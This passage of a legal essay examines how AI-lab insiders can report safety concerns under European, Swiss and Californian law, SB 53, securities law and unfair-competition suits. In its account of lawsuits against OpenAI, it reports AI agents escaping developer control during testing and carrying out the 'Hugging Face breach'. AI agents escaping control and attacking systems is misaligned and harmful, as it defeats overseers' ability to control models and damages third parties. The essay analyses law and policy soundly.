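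This approach treats recklessness and ordinary disagreement as differing in degree. Under the American test from *White*, a debatable decision cannot be gross mismanagement. In Strasbourg, a debate can itself be a reason for disclosure, although a weaker one. If nearly every competent colleague thought two weeks indefensible, the engineer could call the launch reprehensible. If his colleagues were split between his estimate of the risk and his manager's, he would be disclosing a controversy, and a smaller harm to the company could outweigh the case for disclosure.

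### The engineer in Zurich

Switzerland is not bound by the Directive and has no general statute protecting whistleblowers in private companies. Its parliament rejected one in 2020. Swiss courts expect an employee to go to the employer first, then to the authorities, and to the public only as a last resort. An employee who proves that a dismissal was abusive can receive up to six months' pay but cannot get the job back.

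The Convention binds Switzerland but not the engineer's employer. He would have to sue the employer in the Swiss courts and, if he lost, complain to the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland had failed to protect his freedom of expression. The Court has held that states must sometimes protect employees' speech against private employers.

Halet won even though he took data from his employer and broke a legal duty of professional secrecy. An engineer who tells an authority from memory that managers cancelled certain tests has an easier case in that he has taken nothing, although Swiss criminal law also protects trade secrets. His case is harder in that the European Court of Human Rights now weighs all the harm a disclosure may do, including harm to the public, and detailed test results, unlike a tax return, might help someone attack a power grid.

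He could also use the AI Office's channel if the company sells its model in the EU, but the Directive would not oblige Swiss courts to protect his job. Britain and France are parties to the Convention, so his colleagues in London and Paris can rely on it as well as on their own statutes.

### Whether insiders can predict the result

Four of the five dissenting judges in Halet's case wrote that the category of public controversy was "excessively vague". They argued that almost anything can start a debate, including a politician's bank balance or a leader's health. In their view, the judgment left potential whistleblowers and prosecutors facing difficult choices with uncertain outcomes. They also thought it unfair to find a violation when Luxembourg's courts had faithfully applied the criteria then in force.

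The history of the case supports them. Across the two Strasbourg judgments, 23 judges considered the same sixteen documents. Fourteen sided with Halet and nine with Luxembourg. If experienced judges divide like this after months of study, an engineer deciding the night before a launch whether to disclose can hardly predict the outcome. Boot warns that when nobody defines the public interest, many potential whistleblowers will stay silent to be safe. On the other side, Verfassungsblog's *New Wine in Old Bottles* (2023) argues that the judgment still protects whistleblowers too little.

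The Court answers that the public interest depends on the circumstances, so it has to judge each case in context. That is true, but it offers the engineer little reassurance. A stronger answer is that the Court removed one source of uncertainty. Luxembourg's judges had required information to be essential, new and previously unknown, and groups supporting Halet objected that nobody could foresee what would qualify. Since the judgment, a disclosure can qualify even if it only adds to an existing debate.

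The dissenters' objection also matters less to an insider with good evidence of recklessness. They thought the practices Halet exposed fell into the "reprehensible" category, and that the Court did not need the vaguer one to decide his case. They would still have upheld his fine, but they did not argue that only illegal conduct can justify a disclosure. And a clearer rule does not always help the insider, since under section 1102.5 the evaluator can predict that she will lose.

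Legislators can make outcomes more predictable by protecting disclosures based on a reasonable belief, instead of leaving judges to balance every interest afterwards. British law does this for reports to an employer or a listed regulator, where a mistaken warning does little damage. For disclosures to newspapers and other outsiders, where a mistake can do much more damage, judges must decide whether the worker acted reasonably in all the circumstances, which is harder to predict.

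## Recasting a safety concern as a broken promise or a misleading statement

The engineer in Paris could present a rushed test as a breach of the AI Act, and an American insider can try something similar with other laws. The evaluator whose managers cut her test from six weeks to two may be worried only about the power grid, but their decision may also have broken the company's published safety framework, misled its investors or amounted to an unfair business practice. If she reasonably believes it did any of these things, she can report a violation instead of a danger, and many more laws protect her.

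### How SB 53 makes a promise binding

Until 2026, American developers could usually ignore their own safety frameworks without breaking a law. California's SB 53 changed this for frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The state's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these developers to write a framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it.

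The section lists ten subjects the framework must cover. They include how the company decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, how it reviews that work before a release, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights. The section sets no minimum standard for any of the ten.

When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, with the results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

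The section also bars all frontier developers, large or small, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

Suppose the evaluator's company promised six weeks of testing in its framework. Cutting the testing to two weeks would break SB 53, and she could report this without proving anything about the power grid. If the company then published a summary describing six weeks of testing, she could report that as well. Both SB 53's ban on retaliation and section 1102.5 protect reports of such violations. Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo might also qualify for protection today if OpenAI had described security measures for its model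 weights that it did not have.

If a company's safety framework promises only "appropriate" testing, an employee probably has no violation to report. A company that sets itself a low standard and honestly meets it complies with SB 53, however dangerous its model is. Managers can also lower the standard. They must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days, so they could shorten a promised test, release the model the next day and publish the change nearly a month later.

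The ban on false statements can fail her in a similar way. If the company announces that it tested the model "thoroughly" for cyber risks, she may think this misleading, but her managers will reply that they honestly considered two weeks thorough. A court would then have to decide whether that was reasonable, which brings back the dispute about testing she was trying to avoid.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines catastrophic risk narrowly. If the definition leaves out attacks directed by a human hacker, a lie about the danger of such an attack might be lawful under SB 53. The ban on lying about compliance with the framework is not worded with that limit, so the evaluator would do better to rely on that ban.

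Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. In the earlier example, restoring four weeks of testing would have cost the company $40 million, so a manager who considered only the fine would break the promise.

### Allegations against OpenAI under SB 53

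OpenAI has faced at least two public accusations of breaking the law. In one of them, in February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that the company had violated California's new AI safety law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied any violation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The two disagreed about when OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards. The group thought it required them for a model this good at hacking, whereas OpenAI thought it required them only if the model could also work alone for long periods.

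The accusation in September was simpler. In May, OpenAI had published a new framework promising to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company then released preview and full versions of GPT-5.6, followed by GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, counted at least three violations.

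OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and said the new document explained how its existing practices fitted the regulations. But the Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face breach had just illustrated.

Anyone can check this accusation without judging whether Astra is safe, because the promise and the release documents are both public. An insider could still reveal whether OpenAI assigned the tiers and only failed to publish them, or never assessed the models for loss of control at all. The second would be much closer to recklessness, because OpenAI would have ignored its own procedure for a danger it knew about.

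Neither accusation is known to have led to a penalty. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies may choose their own rules and that the law only makes them follow them.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach, and that the law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. In August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An insider could therefore have reported a missing risk tier as a violation, but not the breach, which was one of the most serious accidents any AI company has disclosed.

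### Reporting a fraud on investors

A company that sells shares may not deceive the people who buy them, and two federal laws protect insiders who report such deception. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is securities fraud, certain other frauds, or a violation of any rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set up an SEC programme that pays for useful tips.

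| | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | SEC programme under Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Public companies, their subsidiaries and their contractors | Public or private companies |
| Who must receive the report | A federal agency, Congress, a supervisor or a company investigator | The SEC, before the retaliation |
| Where a dismissed employee complains | OSHA, within 180 days, and later perhaps a federal court | A federal court |
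| Compensation for lost pay | Full pay with interest | Double pay with interest |
| Reward for the tip | None | 10–30% of the money collected, if the penalties exceed $1 million |

Employees at Google and Meta can use section 806 because Meta and Google's parent company are publicly traded. The Supreme Court made the section easier to use in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), ruling that an employee need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate, only that her report contributed to the dismissal.

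Insiders can go to the SEC even if their company is private. The SEC charged Theranos with fraud in 2018, although the blood-testing company had never listed its shares. In 2024, OpenAI insiders complained to the SEC, alleging that the company's confidentiality agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. The securities rule they invoked protected their freedom to warn people about dangers but did not require OpenAI to address those dangers.

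Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Section 806 covers its employees only once the registration takes effect and the company has to report regularly to investors. From then on, an employee who reads a false account of the company's safety testing in an annual report can treat it as possible shareholder fraud. Public companies must also give employees a confidential way to complain to the board's audit committee about accounting and auditing, but this would not help an evaluator with a complaint about a shortened test.

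Going public also encourages a company to warn investors about everything that might go wrong. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four nonprofits against leading AI companies, Anthropic warned in its amended November filing that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. An investor who has read that warning would have difficulty claiming that the company failed to disclose the danger.

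However, a general warning does not excuse hiding a particular event. In a 2021 case about Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as something that might happen when it already has. An insider could use this ruling if her company warned that a model "may" escape its controls and she knew that one already had.

### How Frances Haugen made her case

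Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, left the company in May 2021 with thousands of pages of internal research. She believed that Facebook's products were harming teenagers and spreading hatred, and that managers knew it. Much of this conduct was probably lawful, since American law gives social networks wide freedom to decide what they show people. Her lawyers at the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid therefore filed at least eight complaints with the SEC alleging that Facebook had misled investors.

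Each complaint contrasted public statements with internal documents. Facebook had said, for example, that of the hate speech it removed, its systems found more than 90% before any user reported it. An internal document estimated that the company acted on as little as 3–5% of the hate speech on its platform. Both figures could be true, because the public one covered only the hate speech that Facebook removed. Haugen's lawyers had to prove only that the public figure would have misled an investor, not that it was false.

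They did the same with Instagram, which Facebook owns. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told Congress that social apps could benefit mental health. In the company's own research, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that Haugen had taken its research out of context.

The legal theory made Haugen a securities whistleblower, with a recognised kind of violation to report and a lawful recipient for her complaints. But the SEC is not known to have taken any action against Facebook over them. The pressure on the company came mostly from publicity, after she also gave the documents to The Wall Street Journal and testified before the Senate that October. Neither law in the table protects a disclosure to a newspaper.

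Christian Nielsen, who managed fire-safety engineers for the construction firm AECOM, had less success with the same idea. He complained that a colleague was marking fire-safety drawings as reviewed when nobody had properly reviewed them. After AECOM dismissed him, he sued under section 806, arguing that the practice exposed shareholders to serious losses. In *Nielsen v. AECOM Technology Corp* (2014), a federal appeals court rejected his claim because he had not plausibly connected the drawings to a fraud on shareholders. The claim required that connection, even though the drawings may have mattered a great deal to people who later worked in the buildings.

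The evaluator could easily end up in Nielsen's position. A statement misleads investors only if it concerns something they would consider important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its size. The evaluator puts the chance of a $10 billion attack on the grid at half a percent. Even if the company had to pay for all the damage, the expected loss would be $50 million, or 0.125% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion. Investors might reasonably ignore that risk, even if people who depend on the grid would find it intolerable.

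She has better arguments than this calculation suggests, because an attack could also lead the government to shut the company down. But she would still need a specific public statement to compare with her documents, as Haugen had. Courts usually treat phrases such as "safety is our priority" as too vague to deceive anyone.

### Promises that bind only morally

In September, six companies signed "morally binding" commitments at the White House, including a promise to hire an external auditor. The commitments were neither a law nor a framework under SB 53, so an employee who reports that a signatory missed a deadline cannot cite a violation of either.

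What the company does next can still give the promise legal force. If it announces that it has an auditor when it doesn't, it has probably made a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids. If it writes the auditor commitment into its published framework, SB 53 requires it to comply. And if executives signed in September with no intention of hiring anyone, they may have deceived the public from the start, although an insider would need something like an email to prove it. If the company meant to keep its word, missed the deadline and admitted it, she has nothing to report.

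### Unfair competition and public nuisance

California's Unfair Competition Law is much broader than SB 53. It forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A practice that breaks almost any other law counts as unlawful, and one that is likely to deceive the public counts as fraudulent. A practice can also be unfair without breaking another law, though California's courts have not settled on a test for unfairness to consumers.

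On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under this law and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers or obstructs the community. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its models while experimenting with them. It also alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control, but ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control of them. OpenAI later told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

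Part of California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns misleading statements, and a court could decide that part by comparing the company's assurances with its records. The nuisance claim concerns the danger itself. Bonta told reporters that OpenAI "knowingly tested potentially dangerous AI models without proper oversight" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*), which is close to an allegation of recklessness. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The judge in the tugboat case would not have accepted this as a complete defence, because a whole industry can be careless.

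The suit could help insiders even before a court decides it. Section 1102.5 protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of a statute, but the two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring had no obvious violation to report. Someone who gives the same warning now can say she reasonably believes the practice is a public nuisance, which California defines by statute, and that the state's attorney general agrees. Her argument wouldn't require a broken promise or a false statement, but it would be new, and it will be much weaker if Bonta loses.

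Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT, alleging negligence, defective products and deceptive trade practices (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026). A state can therefore accuse a developer of both deceiving and endangering people in the same suit, and an insider's documents might support both accusations.

The four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, went further than either state. On 12 November they asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. They rely on the Unfair Competition Law and identify five practices they consider unlawful. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), these include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves.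 No ruling has been reported.

The nonprofits' main evidence is the companies' own candid statements about risk. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance that AI will go "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also quote Anthropic's warning about insurance. They use that warning as evidence that Anthropic knows its business is dangerous, although the same warning helps protect the company from a claim that it misled investors.

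An executive's warning shows awareness of a risk, but not that taking the risk is unlawful. The nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, which the law requires of private plaintiffs but not of the attorney general. And their theory may be too broad for a judge to accept. If developing a more capable model were itself illegal, almost anyone at a frontier developer could claim protection for describing their ordinary work. The evaluator wants four more weeks of testing, so she doesn't need a theory that would shut down her employer's main business.

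### Whether a broken company policy should be required

Legislators could make much of this recasting unnecessary by protecting insiders who report dangers even when no law has been broken. In March 2025 a group of experts advising Governor Gavin Newsom of California published a draft report that suggested protecting some disclosures about risks to the public from lawful conduct, but it appeared to limit this protection to conduct that violated a company's own policies.

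Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected to protecting employees only when they report that their company has broken a promise. The Institute for Law & AI published their comments, but they wrote only for themselves. They argued that this limit would be highly unusual, since protection under existing laws that cover warnings about lawful dangers depends on how serious and likely the danger is. They also thought it would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, because a company could keep its employees quiet by promising nothing, and might behave more dangerously as a result.

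They proposed copying the federal phrase "substantial and specific danger" instead. They also wanted a secure government office to receive reports, so that officials would act on them and competitors would not see them. In the final version, published in June, Bommasani and colleagues kept the example of a broken company policy.

The limit has some advantages. A judge can compare a test log with a written policy without estimating the chance of a blackout. The company has fair warning, because it wrote the rule. Most claims based on policy disagreements would fail at once, so managers would not have to defend every launch against any employee who would have waited longer. Companies also still have reasons to publish strong policies, such as reassuring customers and attracting staff who care about safety.

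Experience under SB 53 does not yet show whose prediction is right. OpenAI published its detailed promise about risk tiers in May 2026, months after the penalties took effect, so the penalties did not deter it from being specific. But since the Midas Project's accusation, OpenAI has had an obvious reason to delete the tiers. The vague language that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks predates the law, so SB 53 cannot have caused it.

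Bullock and Arnold still have the better argument, because a broken policy need not be the only ground for protection. SB 53 takes roughly this approach, protecting both reports of a broken framework and certain warnings of catastrophe. A company that promised less would then escape only complaints about broken promises. If the evaluator's managers replaced "six weeks" with "appropriate", the model would be just as dangerous as before, but the draft report's limit would remove her protection.

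### What the insider gives up

An official who receives a report of a misleading statement will mainly want to know whether the statement was misleading. If it was, the company can pay a penalty, correct the statement and leave the model on sale. The evaluator's complaint would be upheld, but she would not get the testing she wanted.

Companies that are open about a risk are also the hardest to report for misleading people about it. Korbak, Balesni and Wang could hardly have presented their worry about monitoring as a deception, because OpenAI had admitted the problem. Coxon's fear about the race between companies would be equally hard to recast.

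An insider also needs legal help to notice many of these violations. An evaluator knows which tests her managers cancelled, but she may never have read the company's prospectus and is unlikely to know what makes a statement material. Anyone who wants to send the SEC an anonymous tip and remain eligible for a reward must use a lawyer. If the evaluator shows her lawyer trade secrets, the company could argue that her real purpose was to stop a launch and that the federal immunity therefore does not cover her.

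She can answer that she had a reason to care about the violation. She has to believe that a violation occurred, but she doesn't have to care more about investors than about the grid. She also doesn't have to leave the danger out of her report. The cancelled tests help show why the company's statement mattered, so she can describe them fully and still be reporting a violation.
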